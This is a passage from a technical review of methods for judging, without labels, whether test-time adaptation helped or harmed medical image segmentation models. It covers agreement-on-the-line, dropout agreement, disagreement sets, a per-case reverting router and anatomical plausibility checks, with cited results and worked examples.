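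| Share of images the model calls positive | Entropy ratio | Correction factor |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 30% | 0.88 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 9.7 |
| 5% | 0.29 | 43 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 1,900 |

If 5% of patients have the disease and a sound model calls 5% of the images positive, AETTA multiplies its dropout disagreement by about 43. A disagreement of 2% becomes an estimated error of 85%, and anything above 2.3% gives an estimate of more than 100%.

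The correction can also rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose the sound model has a dropout disagreement of 1%, which gives an estimated error of 43%. A harmful update makes the model call 10% of the images positive, so at least 5% of its answers are now wrong, and disagreement rises to 3%. Because the correction factor has dropped to 9.7, the estimated error falls to 29% even though the update was harmful, which is a case of silent degradation.

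Replacing log K with the entropy of the expected patient mix would give the sound model a factor of 1. But the model with too many positives would still get a higher factor, because its predictions are more evenly spread than they should be. A better correction would penalize departures from the expected mix in both directions, and the hospital would need to know that mix.

### Fitting a line through many models

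Another approach uses several models and labeled images from the original hospital. When the models' accuracy on new data is plotted against their accuracy on the original data, the points often lie close to a straight line. Agreement between pairs of models often follows the same line, a pattern known as agreement-on-the-line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a hospital can use it to find the line, then estimate a model's accuracy on the new data from its accuracy on the original data.

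In *Reliable Test-Time Adaptation via Agreement-on-the-Line*, Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023) apply this idea to adapted models. They first transform every rate with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100% and makes the points fit a line better. They measure how often each pair of models agrees on the original and the new images, and fit a slope a and an intercept c to those points. For each model, the estimate is then

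Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(original accuracy) + c

With a slope of 0.75 and an intercept of zero, a model that is 95% accurate on the original images would be about 89% accurate on the new ones. This method only requires agreement and accuracy to change in the same way between the two datasets, whereas the method of Jiang and colleagues requires the models to agree as often as they are right.

On photographs with heavy random noise, the accuracy estimate had a mean error of 14.22% for unadapted models and 1.51% after Tent. The fuller version of the study, *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2024), revises the error before adaptation to 11.99% in one place and 10.76% in another, and the error after Tent to 2.34%, which is still a large improvement.

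Kim and colleagues explain it with a result for simple linear classifiers. If the new data differ from the original only in the scale of each class's mean and spread, the classifiers' accuracies on the two datasets lie exactly on a line. They checked this condition in the features that feed a network's final layer. For noisy photographs, the average cosine similarity between the class means and the originals was 0.69 before adaptation and 0.99 after recalibration alone, where 1 means identical directions. Their result covers only accuracy, but *Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data* has since provided guarantees for agreement in linear classifiers.

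Averaged over all corruptions, recalibration reduced the estimates' error from 6.02 to 1.12 points on CIFAR10-C, but the error rose slightly from 6.00 to 6.16 points on ImageNet-C. The recalibrated models' mean confidence was a better estimate of their accuracy there, with an error of 2.86 points.

### Did the line identify harmful updates?

The earlier version of the study compares estimated and actual changes in accuracy for four adaptation methods on eight datasets. Thirteen of the 32 updates were harmful. The estimate had the correct sign for all 32, so the missed-harm rate and the harm rate among accepted updates were both zero.

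This is an excellent result, but a hospital should not expect to match it. The figures are probably averages over many networks, and a hospital needs the right answer for one network. The estimates were also less accurate for the size of a change than for its sign. For Tent on ImageNet photographs with heavy noise, the estimated gain was 14.64 points and the actual gain was 25.79. At least nine of the 13 harmful updates were on datasets where unadapted models already followed a line, so accuracy was easy to estimate both before and after adaptation.

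Kim and colleagues trained networks to detect tumors in tissue patches from three hospitals in the Camelyon17 dataset and tested them on 85,054 patches from another hospital. Tent lowered the average error rate from 34.07% to 14.37%. The accuracy estimate was off by 12.88 points for the unadapted networks and by 2.29 points after Tent. Tent's gain of almost 20 points was large enough to detect despite these errors, but an error of 12.88 points in the estimate before adaptation could hide a smaller loss of accuracy.

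Plain agreement between models, without the line, was off by 6.49 points after Tent. The labeled original images therefore made a substantial difference.

The line can also help a hospital choose among adapted models. If it slopes upward, the model with the highest accuracy on the original images should also be the most accurate at the new site. When Kim and colleagues used this rule to choose Tent's learning rate on Camelyon17, accuracy was 1.14 points below the best available. When they chose the learning rate with the lowest entropy instead, accuracy was 48.37 points below the best. Cygert and colleagues had found the same problem with entropy on photographs.

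### What the line needs and when it fails

Kim and colleagues used more than 30 network architectures, far more than a hospital would have, but they found that a single architecture adapted with different settings could also produce a line. A hospital using Tent could vary the learning rate, the number of steps and the batch size. Recalibration has no learning rate or gradient steps, so the hospital could vary only the batch size and, if the vendor supplies them, saved copies of the model from different stages of training.

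The hospital also needs labeled images from the original site, which privacy rules may prevent the vendor from sharing. A small sample may be enough, since on Camelyon17, 1% of the original data still gave better estimates than the alternatives Kim and colleagues tried.

The linear relationship was weaker for networks without batch normalization and for a method that adapts only the final classifier. Nielen and colleagues' Camelyon networks, some of which collapsed under Tent, had no batch normalization, so the good result on Camelyon17 may not apply to them. Results for very small learning rates also deviated from the line on ImageNet-C, and choosing a model by its original accuracy then led to a loss of 9.70 points.

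The worst case was TTT, a method that adapts by training on an extra task such as predicting how far an image has been rotated. Across its learning rates, models that were more accurate on the original images were less accurate on the new ones, so the line for accuracy sloped downward. Agreement did not reverse with it, and a hospital without labels from the new site could therefore have missed the problem.

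### Dropout agreement for segmentation

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *TEGDA*, adapt the dropout idea to segmentation. They compare the model's mask with the masks from ten dropout runs and compute the average Dice between them, A. Dropout masks tend to agree inside an organ and differ only slightly at its border, so A is usually higher than the true Dice. To correct for this, they lower the score when the predictions are uncertain:

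score = A · (1 − E / log C)

Here E is the average entropy per pixel and C is the number of classes. If A is 0.90 and E is 5% of log C, the score is 0.855. This correction penalizes high entropy, unlike AETTA's, which penalizes a low entropy of the average prediction.

The correction may be too weak for images that are mostly background. In the 2026 cardiac study by Wang and colleagues, mean entropy never rose much above 0.02. With four classes, entropy that low would lower the score by less than 2%. Dropout should raise entropy somewhat, but the formula as Zhou and colleagues write it also divides E by the number of classes, so with four classes the correction cannot lower the score by more than 25%.

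They tested the score on heart MRI, using a network trained on scans from one scanner vendor and adapted to those of another. Its correlation with true Dice was 0.83, higher than that of entropy, variance between dropout runs, or uncorrected agreement. This suggests that the score can find badly segmented images. Agreement within an ensemble is also useful for this. The result does not establish that a higher score after adaptation means a better model, because the correlation was calculated across different images rather than by comparing two models on the same image.

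Zhou and colleagues use the score to guide adaptation rather than to accept or reject it. TEGDA stores features from high-scoring images, uses them to improve predictions on low-scoring ones, and gives less weight to doubtful predictions when it updates the model. On that vendor's heart scans, mean Dice rose from 77.05% for the unadapted model to 83.78%, compared with 80.84% for the best of five other methods. A network trained on adult brain tumors improved from 53.17% to 58.27% when adapted to children's tumors.

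Selecting the stored images by this score instead of entropy accounted for part of the gain on the heart scans, raising Dice by about one point for each of the three heart structures. Zhou and colleagues do not report how many patients' masks got worse. A hospital that adapted its model with TEGDA would need a different signal to check the result, because the score has already influenced the update.

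## Comparing segmentations before and after adaptation

A hospital that keeps its unadapted model can run it and the adapted model on the same scan and compare the two masks. Any gain or loss in pixel accuracy must come from the pixels where the masks differ, called the disagreement set.

### What the disagreement set reveals about accuracy

Suppose the models label n pixels and differ on d of them. On all the other pixels they give the same answer, so they are right or wrong together, and those pixels cancel when the hospital subtracts one accuracy from the other. Within the disagreement set, let the adapted model be right on a share r₁ of the pixels and the unadapted model on a share r₀. The adapted model then gets d·r₁ − d·r₀ more pixels right. Dividing by n gives

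change in accuracy = (d / n) · (r₁ − r₀)

For example, the adapted and unadapted models label 10,000 pixels as organ or background and differ on 400. If the adapted model is right on 250 of these and the unadapted model on the other 150, adaptation raises accuracy by 0.04 × (0.625 − 0.375) = 0.01, or one percentage point. If the adapted model is right on only 150, accuracy falls by one point. The same pair of masks could occur in both cases, and only the expert's labels would distinguish them.

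Since r₁ − r₀ lies between −1 and 1, accuracy cannot rise or fall by more than d / n. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, proves a general version for any bounded error measure that depends only on the prediction and the true label, and traces the idea to McNemar's 1947 work on paired comparisons. If two models disagree on 1% of cases and the hospital can tolerate a two-point loss in accuracy, it can accept the update without labels. In Balachandran's experiments, 56% of benign updates, such as retraining a classifier or storing its weights at lower precision, passed a check of this kind, but adaptation to a new scanner may well change more answers.

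Larger disagreement between the two segmentations doesn't show whether adaptation helped or hurt. *Launch and Iterate* (Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, 2016) describes a classifier that corrects 10% of another's answers and spoils 9%, so the two disagree on 19% of cases but accuracy rises by only one percentage point.

### Why Dice is harder to bound

The identity holds for accuracy, but medical segmentation studies usually report Dice, which also depends on the pixels where the models agree. Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings*, give a ten-item example. (For a two-class mask, the F1 score and Dice are the same number.)

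A hospital could have an expert label every pixel where the two models disagree and still not know which model has the better Dice. For example, suppose the organ covers four of ten pixels. The unadapted model marks six pixels as organ, and the adapted model drops three of them. Only one of the dropped pixels is organ, so accuracy rises by ten percentage points. If the other three organ pixels lie where both models marked organ, Dice rises from 0.80 to 0.86. If they lie where neither model marked organ, Dice falls from 0.20 to 0.

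*Exact Dice Degradation Envelopes for Label-Free Segmentation Update Selection* (2026) gives a formula for the largest loss of Dice that replacing one mask with another could cause, whatever the true outline is. Suppose the old and new masks have 100 pixels each and share 90, so that their Dice with each other is 0.9. If the old mask were exactly right, switching to the new one would lower Dice by 0.1, from 1 to 0.9. The loss would be larger if the true structure consisted only of the ten pixels that the new mask dropped, because Dice would then fall from 0.18 to 0. Such a tiny structure is implausible for a liver, but it might be a small lesion.

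### Equal averages, different patients

Average accuracy can stay the same while many individual predictions change. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) describes two networks with the same design and training photographs but different random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, yet they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If the changes split evenly between corrections and new errors, replacing one network with the other would turn 5.2% of the answers from right to wrong.

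*Should This Case Be Adapted?*, the 2026 cardiac study, examines the same problem in medical segmentation. Wang and colleagues applied a trained nnU-Net, a widely used segmentation network, to 230 heart MRI cases from a scanner vendor outside its training domain. They adapted the network to each case separately, using four Tent-style steps to lower entropy and a penalty for moving far from the original weights.

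Mean Dice changed by +0.00006, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0012 to +0.0014. The 58.7% of cases that got worse lost 0.005 on average, and the other 41.3% gained 0.007. A loss that small would probably not matter clinically for most patients, but a site that monitored only the mean would also have missed larger losses.

A different number of steps might suit the whole group better, but the best number is hard to choose in advance. Wang and colleagues found that, by their measure, two steps did the least harm on 20 separate calibration scans, but three did the least on the 230 evaluation scans. They therefore looked for a signal they could use to decide case by case.

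### Disagreement ratio, regions and harmful accepted area

Wang and colleagues use "prediction fragmentation" for measurements of the disagreement set that need only the two masks. The disagreement ratio is the share of all voxels on which the models differ. The number of disagreement regions is the count of connected groups of at least 16 differing voxels. For the heart scans, they first reduced every mask to heart and background, so a voxel relabeled from one heart chamber to another does not count as a difference.

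Measuring harm requires comparing each region with the expert's mask. A region is harmful if the adapted model makes more errors in it than the unadapted model. Harmful accepted area is the total size of the harmful regions divided by the size of the whole disagreement set. Because computing it requires labels, it can be used to test a label-free signal but not as the signal itself.

Here is an invented example with a 10,000-pixel image and 100 differing pixels:

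| Part of the disagreement set | Pixels | Unadapted model right | Adapted model right | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 50 | 30 | 20 | Harmful |
| Region B | 30 | 0 | 30 | Beneficial |
| Groups smaller than 16 pixels | 20 | 10 | 10 | Not scored |

The disagreement ratio is 0.01, there are two regions, and harmful accepted area is 50/100, or 0.5. Yet the adapted model is right on 60 of the differing pixels and the unadapted model on 40, so adaptation raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. Harmful accepted area counts all of region A as harmful, even though adaptation improved 20 of the pixels there.

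The measure can also detect damage that Dice does not measure. On one heart slice, four steps of adaptation raised Dice from 0.55 to 0.56 while harmful accepted area reached 0.90. The adapted model had greatly enlarged the region it labeled as right ventricle, although the expert had marked no right ventricle on that slice. The averaged Dice score did not count false voxels of an absent structure.

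Wang and colleagues also compared harmful accepted area with the adapted model's HD95, the boundary distance described earlier. The rank correlation was 0.62 on 34 difficult prostate scans but only 0.27 on the heart scans, probably because most of the edits there were tiny.

A score of zero needs careful interpretation because a rule that always discards the adapted model and returns the original mask makes no edits, and so gets a perfect score. The score is also zero when every group of differing voxels contains fewer than 16 voxels, which happened in 376 of the 920 combinations of heart scan and adaptation step.

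### Fragmentation tracks edited area but not lost Dice

The table compares four label-free signals. It lists each signal's rank correlation with harmful accepted area, pooled over the four steps. The AUROC columns show how well each signal, measured after one step, identified the cases whose Dice score would fall. Gradient norm is the size of the gradient that drives the adaptation. The study gives no cardiac AUROC for entropy.

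| Signal | Correlation, cardiac | Correlation, prostate | AUROC for lost Dice, cardiac | AUROC for lost Dice, prostate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of disagreement regions | 0.597 | 0.594 | 0.434 | 0.464 |
| Disagreement ratio | 0.516 | 0.557 | 0.425 | 0.446 |
| Gradient norm | 0.146 | 0.270 | 0.374 | 0.441 |
| Entropy | 0.032 | 0.119 | – | 0.555 |

Fragmentation had a much better correlation than entropy or gradient norm. It is also fast, taking about 37 milliseconds per step compared with 150 for gradient norm. Wang and colleagues also tested agreement among dropout runs, which had a correlation of 0.047 on the heart scans. That was hardly a fair test of dropout, because they had to add it to a network trained without it.

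The region count's 0.597 is partly due to how the measures are defined. A scan with no region of at least 16 voxels has a region count of zero, so its harmful accepted area must also be zero. These matches make up 41% of the cardiac data points, and they don't raise the figures for entropy or gradient norm. Such matches raise the disagreement ratio's figure less, so its 0.516 may be a better guide.

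Pooling the steps also puts gradient norm at a disadvantage. On the prostate scans, its correlation was 0.46 to 0.59 at the first three steps, not far below the region count's, but fell to 0.14 at the fourth. When Wang and colleagues used each signal after one step to identify the third of prostate cases with the most harmful accepted area, the region count, gradient norm and entropy all had an AUROC of about 0.68.

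None of the signals predicted which cases would lose Dice, with AUROCs ranging from 0.37 to 0.56. The lowest value, for gradient norm on the heart scans, means that a large gradient was more often followed by an improvement. This failure is unsurprising given the identity, because the direction of the change depends on which model is right inside the disagreement set.

A hospital also could not use fragmentation to separate the good edits from the bad ones. On the difficult prostate scans, 90% of the beneficial regions were small (less than 5% of the disagreement set), compared with 79% of the harmful ones, so filtering out small regions would have removed a larger share of the beneficial regions than of the harmful ones. The harmful regions also tended to lie closer to the largest area of change.

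### A router that reverts, curtails or keeps adaptation

Wang and colleagues turned the signal into a rule for each case, which they call a router. On the heart scans it works as follows:

1. Predict a mask with the delivered weights.
2. Take one adaptation step and predict a second mask.
3. Compute the disagreement ratio between the two masks.
4. Compare it with two cut-points that divide the 20 calibration scans into thirds.

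If the ratio is above the upper cut-point, about 26 voxels in 100,000, the router discards the adaptation and returns the original mask. If the ratio is between the cut-points, the router takes a second step and then moves the weights halfway back to their original values. If the ratio is below the lower cut-point, the router takes three steps and keeps the result.

The prostate version uses the number of regions instead of the ratio. It reverts the cases with the most regions and keeps a single step for all others. For a third dataset, Prostate158, Wang and colleagues reused the cardiac design and recomputed only the cut-points, on 32 separate scans.

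The table compares the router with adapting every case for three steps, the number of steps that in hindsight gave the lowest harmful accepted area on each dataset. The last row shows the results when Wang and colleagues assigned cases to the router's groups at random, without changing the size of any group.

| | Cardiac | Prostate | Prostate158 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 230 | 93 | 126 |
| Cases reverted by the router | 130 | 42 | 39 |
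| Dice, unadapted | 0.849 | 0.738 | 0.799 |
| Dice, three steps on every case | 0.850 | 0.751 | 0.802 |
| Dice, router | 0.849 | 0.739 | 0.800 |
| Harmful accepted area, three steps | 0.129 | 0.171 | 0.228 |
| Harmful accepted area, router | 0.013 | 0.099 | 0.139 |
| Harmful accepted area, random groups | 0.060 | 0.133 | 0.164 |

On the heart scans, the router cut harmful accepted area by 90% without a measurable loss of Dice. With four steps, Dice fell in 58.7% of cases and rose in 41.3%; with the router, it fell in 20.0% and rose in 23.5%.

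Much of this improvement comes from adapting fewer cases. Reverting 130 of the 230 cases at random would have left about 25.5% of all cases worse off, if the remaining cases lost Dice at the original rate. The router left 20.0% worse off, only about five points lower. Of the 100 cases whose adaptation it accepted, 46 still lost Dice.

The same is true of harmful accepted area. Only 17 of the 230 final masks contained an edit large enough to score. Those 17 averaged 0.180, and the other 213 counted as zero. Low disagreement did not mean that adaptation was helping, since the cases that the router rated safest, and therefore adapted the most, had almost no beneficial area.

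The unadapted model had the same Dice score as the router and, by definition, no harmful accepted area, so leaving the model unadapted was the best choice for these scans. Wang and colleagues answer that a hospital cannot know this beforehand. On driving photographs, their router improved on the unadapted model's mean overlap by 0.007 to 0.010 in fog, rain and snow, but scored 0.0015 lower at night.

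Another way to avoid harmful updates is to improve the predictions without changing the weights. *When Online Adaptation Hurts* (2026) tests this on the same collection of heart scans, using a different protocol that covers several scanner vendors in turn. The method averages a frozen model's predictions over geometrically transformed copies of each image. It raised mean Dice by 1.06 percentage points over the unadapted model, more than any of the weight-updating methods tested. Some patients' masks could still have become worse even though the average improved.

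### When reverting gives up real gains

Adaptation helped more on the prostate scans, where one step on every case raised mean Dice from 0.738 to 0.752. The router reduced harmful accepted area but eliminated nearly all of that gain.

The router reverted the wrong cases for this purpose. The unadapted model's mean Dice was 0.578 on the reverted cases and 0.869 on the others, so the router had selected the scans that the model segmented poorly, which had the most room for improvement. On a subset of 34 difficult cases, one adaptation step raised mean Dice from 0.556 to 0.589.

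Adapting every prostate case for four steps made 48.4% of them worse. With the router, 29.0% of all cases lost Dice, slightly more than the 26.5% expected from random reversion by the same rough calculation as before. The router accepted adaptation in 51 cases, of which 27 (53%) lost Dice. The comparison is inexact because these cases received one step instead of four, but there is no sign that the router separated helpful updates from harmful ones.

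### How much the ranking contributed

Random assignment is a useful control because any rule that reverts many cases will lower harmful accepted area. Ranking by disagreement clearly helped on the heart scans, since none of 1,000 random assignments got as low as the router's 0.013, and replacing disagreement with entropy gave 0.054. Random assignment still achieved about 59% of the router's reduction from the three-step level.

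On the prostate scans, the router beat random assignment, but Wang and colleagues could not distinguish its performance from that of rankings based on entropy or on the model's highest class probability.

Prostate158 is the cleanest test because nobody had used it to design the router. On this dataset, the harmful accepted area fell by 39%, from 0.228 to 0.139, but the ranking contributed little. The random assignments omitted the halfway step back to the original weights. When the router also omitted that step, it scored 0.161, compared with an average of 0.164 for the random assignments, and 39.5% of them did at least as well.

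Wang and colleagues then replaced the entropy-based updates with two other adaptation methods, GraTa (at two learning rates) and DeYO, which also considers whether a prediction depends on an object's shape. Across these three set-ups and two datasets, random assignment achieved 69% to 86% of the router's reduction.

Another reason to discount the cardiac result is that Wang and colleagues tried twelve versions of the router on the same 230 heart scans they later used to report it. Those trials determined which signal the router used, what it did with the middle group and how many steps it allowed the lowest group. Refitting the cut-points on 20 separate scans did not undo these choices. Wang and colleagues disclose this and suggest treating the 39% to 42% reductions on the two prostate datasets as the better estimate of what the design can do.

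### What a hospital would need before using the signal

A hospital without labels could compute the masks, the disagreement ratio and the cut-points, since the cut-points are only percentiles of the signal on calibration scans. It would still need labeled scans to choose what to do with each group and to check that the cases it keeps adapting gain more than they lose. That check would have exposed the problem on the prostate scans. Wang and colleagues assume that such a labeled set exists and say their method does not cover sites without one.

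Borrowing cut-points from another site or task is risky. On retinal images, the disagreement ratio was about 40 times as high as on heart scans. A rule with the medical cut-points reverted 97.8% of cases, which left mean Dice at the unadapted model's 0.635, while adapting every case would have raised it to 0.646. Small calibration sets also add uncertainty. When Wang and colleagues resampled their 20 cardiac calibration scans, the new cut-points typically moved about 15% of the evaluation cases to a different group.

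The type of network matters too. With a transformer in place of the nnU-Net, the edits to the heart masks were mostly scattered voxels, and the correlation between the disagreement ratio and harmful accepted area dropped to 0.15. The region count still correlated with harmful area at 0.67, but only eight of the 230 cases had any.

None of these experiments tested recalibration alone. The nnU-Net used instance normalization, which computes a new mean and variance from each image, so it had no stored statistics to replace. A hospital could compare masks before and after recalibration in the same way, but the signal might behave differently if recalibration changed much more of the mask than a few small gradient steps do. When Wang and colleagues raised the learning rate twentyfold and doubled the number of steps to eight on the driving photographs, the correlation between the number of regions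 and harmful accepted area fell from 0.503 to −0.147. It was already negative after the first step.

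## Anatomical shape as a check

Comparing the masks from before and after an update shows where they differ but not which is right. Anatomy can help decide between them. For example, a heart has one left ventricle, so a mask that shows two must contain an error. A plausibility check looks for such errors using only the predicted mask. A hospital could run it on the masks from both versions of the model and keep the version that produces fewer impossible shapes.

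### Rules for a valid heart

The simplest plausibility checks are hand-written rules. Painchaud, Skandarani and colleagues (2020), in *Cardiac Segmentation with Strong Anatomical Guarantees*, wrote 16 of them for MRI slices that cut across the heart. In these slices, the left ventricle is a round pool of blood inside a closed ring of muscle, the myocardium, and the right ventricle sits against the outside of the ring. A mask is invalid if any of the following is true:

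- The left ventricle, right ventricle or myocardium has a hole or a sharp indentation, or appears in more than one piece.
- There is a gap between the myocardium and either ventricle.
- The right ventricle does not touch the myocardium at all.
- The left ventricle touches the right ventricle or the background, which means that the ring is open.
- The left ventricle or the myocardium is too far from circular.

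Rules such as the last one need a threshold. Painchaud and colleagues chose thresholds using expert masks of healthy and diseased hearts, so that no clinically relevant mask would fail. They wrote another 12 rules for ultrasound, including a limit on how thin the muscle can be relative to the ventricle's width. Rules can also limit size, as the MedAdaptAgent release rule does for the foreground.

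### Do implausible masks have low Dice?

Painchaud and colleagues applied their MRI rules to the masks that 11 segmentation methods had produced for 1,076 test slices. They then repaired every invalid mask with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a mask into a short code (32 numbers here) and rebuilds the mask from it. They moved the code of each invalid mask toward the nearest of four million valid codes, just far enough for the rebuilt mask to pass every rule. Each row of the table shows one method.

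| Mean Dice | Invalid slices, of 1,076 | Mean Dice after repair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.926 | 128 | 0.923 |
| 0.915 | 55 | 0.912 |
| 0.914 | 79 | 0.910 |
| 0.913 | 55 | 0.910 |
| 0.910 | 82 | 0.907 |
| 0.907 | 324 | 0.903 |
| 0.892 | 139 | 0.889 |
| 0.891 | 287 | 0.887 |
| 0.891 | 185 | 0.886 |
| 0.835 | 89 | 0.833 |
| 0.800 | 572 | 0.752 |

Methods with more invalid slices tended to have lower Dice. The rank correlation between the two, calculated from these figures, is 0.66. But the most accurate method broke a rule on 12% of slices, while the second least accurate broke one on only 8%.

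For seven methods on 2,000 ultrasound images, the same calculation gives −0.21, so the methods with more invalid masks were, if anything, slightly more accurate. This comparison is less fair because three of the methods outlined two structures instead of three, so fewer rules applied to their masks. Both correlations compare whole methods, so they do not give the chance that a particular implausible mask has a low Dice score.

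The repair is more informative because it lets us compare masks of the same slices. It eliminated invalid slices for all 11 methods, but mean Dice fell slightly for each. The least accurate method went from 572 invalid slices to none, while its Dice fell from 0.800 to 0.752. A hospital that counted broken anatomical rules would have seen a large improvement in this method and missed the drop in Dice. The method's average Hausdorff distance (the largest boundary error) did improve, from 27.5 to 10.2 mm.

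### Scoring a mask with a denoising autoencoder

Rules catch only the errors that someone thought to write down. A denoising autoencoder learns what valid masks look like from examples. Karani and colleagues built theirs as follows:

1. Take the reference masks from the original training data.
2. Corrupt each one by copying up to 200 cubes, each up to 20 voxels wide, from random places in the mask to other random places.
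3. Train a network to turn the corrupted masks back into the originals.
4. Give the network a newly predicted mask, and compute the Dice between that mask and the restored version.

The plausibility score is the Dice in the last step. If a mask resembles the training masks, the network should leave it almost unchanged and the score will be close to 1. Suppose a predicted mask contains a well-shaped prostate of 1,000 voxels and a stray blob of 200 voxels. If the network removes only the blob, the score is 2,000/2,200, or 0.91.

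The autoencoder does not take the scan as input, so a change in contrast cannot affect it directly. But a model on a new scanner may make errors unlike the copied cubes used to train the autoencoder, and the restored mask is then unreliable. Karani, Brunner and colleagues (2022) argue more generally in *A Field of Experts Prior for Adapting Neural Networks at Test Time* that a network that models valid masks can fail on unfamiliar input, just as the segmentation network does. They add that variational autoencoders sometimes assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar data than to their training data.

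### Adapting a model until its masks look plausible

Karani and colleagues (2020) used the score to drive adaptation. They placed a small three-layer network in front of the segmentation network to adjust the scan's contrast. For each new scan, their method changes only this small network, step by step, to bring the predicted mask closer to its restored version, and keeps the settings that gave the highest plausibility score. Adapting to the first scan from a new site took about an hour. Later scans took about 12 minutes each if they started from the first scan's settings.

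The table shows mean Dice on five sets of 20 to 24 test scans. "Restored mask" means that the autoencoder's output replaced the predicted mask without any adaptation, as in *Post-DAE* (Larrazabal, Martínez and colleagues, 2020). The last column is for a network trained on labeled scans from the new dataset.

| Test scans | Unadapted | Small network adapted | All layers adapted | Restored mask | Trained on new labels |
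|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, same type of MRI | 0.753 | 0.800 | 0.671 | 0.706 | 0.896 |
| Brain, different type of MRI | 0.083 | 0.733 | 0.650 | 0.112 | 0.867 |
| Prostate, Zurich | 0.769 | 0.790 | 0.718 | 0.789 | 0.817 |
| Prostate, PROMISE12 | 0.786 | 0.858 | 0.606 | 0.823 | 0.834 |
| Heart, right ventricle | 0.744 | 0.742 | 0.713 | 0.746 | 0.806 |

Adapting the small network raised mean Dice on four of the five sets. On PROMISE12, adaptation even outperformed a network trained on 20 labeled scans from that dataset.

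The autoencoder and an atlas, the average of the training masks, both contributed to the largest gain. On the second set of brain scans, the tissues had very different contrast from the training scans, and the first predictions were too poor for the autoencoder to restore. Karani and colleagues therefore first pulled each predicted mask toward the atlas and switched to the autoencoder later. The atlas was easy to use because the brain scans were already aligned with one another.

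Adaptation did not help on the heart, where HD95 rose from 13.90 to 15.29. Karani and colleagues note that the unadapted model was already fairly good, although the network trained on new labels did better.

Adapting all the layers gave the method more freedom to make masks plausible, but the results were worse. Dice fell below the unadapted model's on four of the five sets, but HD95 improved on all five. The masks lost their stray pieces and looked more like real organs, although their edges became less accurate. A hospital that judged these updates by plausibility would probably have accepted them.

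Passing a mask through the autoencoder repeatedly has a similar effect. On the first set of brain scans, Dice was 0.706 after one pass, 0.633 after ten and 0.529 after 100. The output still looked like a brain, but it matched the patient's scan less and less.

### Using shape only to judge

Karani and colleagues also plotted the plausibility score against true Dice as the small network adapted, and the two rose together for individual patients at two sites. This comparison is close to what a hospital needs because it follows the same scan as the model changes. However, they give no correlation coefficient. Their method also maximizes the score, so the circularity objection to checking Tent with entropy applies here too. Recalibration does not use the shape of the masks, so a shape score is a more independent check on recalibration than on their method.

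*An Alarm System for Segmentation Algorithm Based on Shape Model* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2019) uses shape only to assess masks. Liu and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder on expert masks alone, so that it would reconstruct badly shaped masks poorly and give them a high loss. A second model predicts a quality score from that loss. They report that, for several 3D segmentation methods, these predictions were more reliable than those from standard quality measures. The system was built to find bad masks, which is a different task from choosing between two models, and the same caveat applies to TEGDA's score.

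### A plausible mask with the wrong volume

Suppose a patient's left ventricle holds 100 mL and a model outlines it perfectly. After recalibration, the mask keeps its shape but shrinks to 80 mL, entirely inside the true outline. Its Dice score is 2 × 80 / (100 + 80), or 0.889, and it understates the volume by a fifth.

None of the checks described so far is likely to detect this. The mask is still in one piece, has no holes and is just as round as before. If the myocardium mask expands to fill the space, the ring stays closed. The ultrasound rule about muscle thickness would not help either, because it rejects only muscle that is too thin. A volume limit that allows for both small and large patients would accept both 80 mL and 100 mL.

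A denoising autoencoder has the same problem. A 20% loss of volume shrinks each dimension of the ventricle by only about 7%, since 0.93 cubed is roughly 0.8. For a round ventricle of this size, the boundary moves by about 2 mm, little more than one pixel in many heart scans. Karani and colleagues randomly rescaled the masks by up to 10% in either direction when training their autoencoder, so it learned to treat a slightly smaller organ as normal.

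The error could still matter to the patient. Doctors use the ventricle's volumes before and after the heart contracts to calculate the ejection fraction, the share of blood that leaves the ventricle with each beat. If the true volumes are 100 and 40 mL, the ejection fraction is 60%. If the model shrinks only the first mask, so that the measured volume is 80 mL, the calculated ejection fraction is 50%.

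A shape check can also give the worse mask a higher score. If the unadapted model's 100 mL mask has a slightly ragged edge and the recalibrated model's 80 mL mask is smooth, the smaller mask will score higher even though it is worse.

### Plausible but wrong in practice

Methods that repair masks provide indirect evidence of how often this matters, because they make the shape more plausible without using the scan again. Larrazabal and colleagues trained Post-DAE on masks that they had corrupted by adding or removing random shapes, thickening or thinning the organ, and swapping labels near its border. On rough lung masks from chest X-rays, it raised mean Dice from 0.781 to 0.865. On a poor set of left-ventricle masks, Dice rose only from 0.46 to 0.47, although the Hausdorff distance fell by 15%. On their most accurate X-ray masks, the Hausdorff distance fell by 16%, but Dice dropped from 0.956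 to 0.951.

A newer shape model had a similar effect across more sites. Pal and Awate (2026), in *Learning a Sampling-Free Variational DNN Plugin from Tiny Training Sets*, describe each mask as a blend of 3 to 16 basic patterns learned from 150 masks per organ. They used the model to repair the output of 15 segmentation methods on seven test sets from other hospitals or scanners, covering the heart muscle, prostate, fetal head and neuroretinal rim (a ring of tissue at the back of the eye). Averaged over the methods, HD95 fell by 36% to 54%, depending on the test set, but Dice rose by only 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points.

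On one of the retinal sets, mean Dice was still only 70.2% after the repair, compared with 90.9% on images from the training dataset. The repaired rims had plausible shapes but often did not match the expert's outline. Pal and Awate acknowledge that their method cannot improve a mask that is wrong but already has a valid shape.

They also retested Karani's adaptation method on the same retinal set. Its Dice was 67.9%, below the 71.7% of an ordinary U-Net, but its HD95 was half as large (10.5 pixels versus 21.1). The two segmentation networks differed in size, so adaptation may not explain the lower Dice. Still, these results suggest that shape checks are better at revealing stray pieces and other gross errors than small errors along the whole boundary.

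### Correct masks of diseased anatomy

Plausibility checks can also reject correct masks. Larrazabal and colleagues tested Post-DAE on 38 chest X-rays of patients with tuberculosis, in which fluid hid part of the lungs. Radiologists had drawn two masks for each pair of lungs, one covering only the air-filled part and the other covering the whole lungs as they would normally appear.

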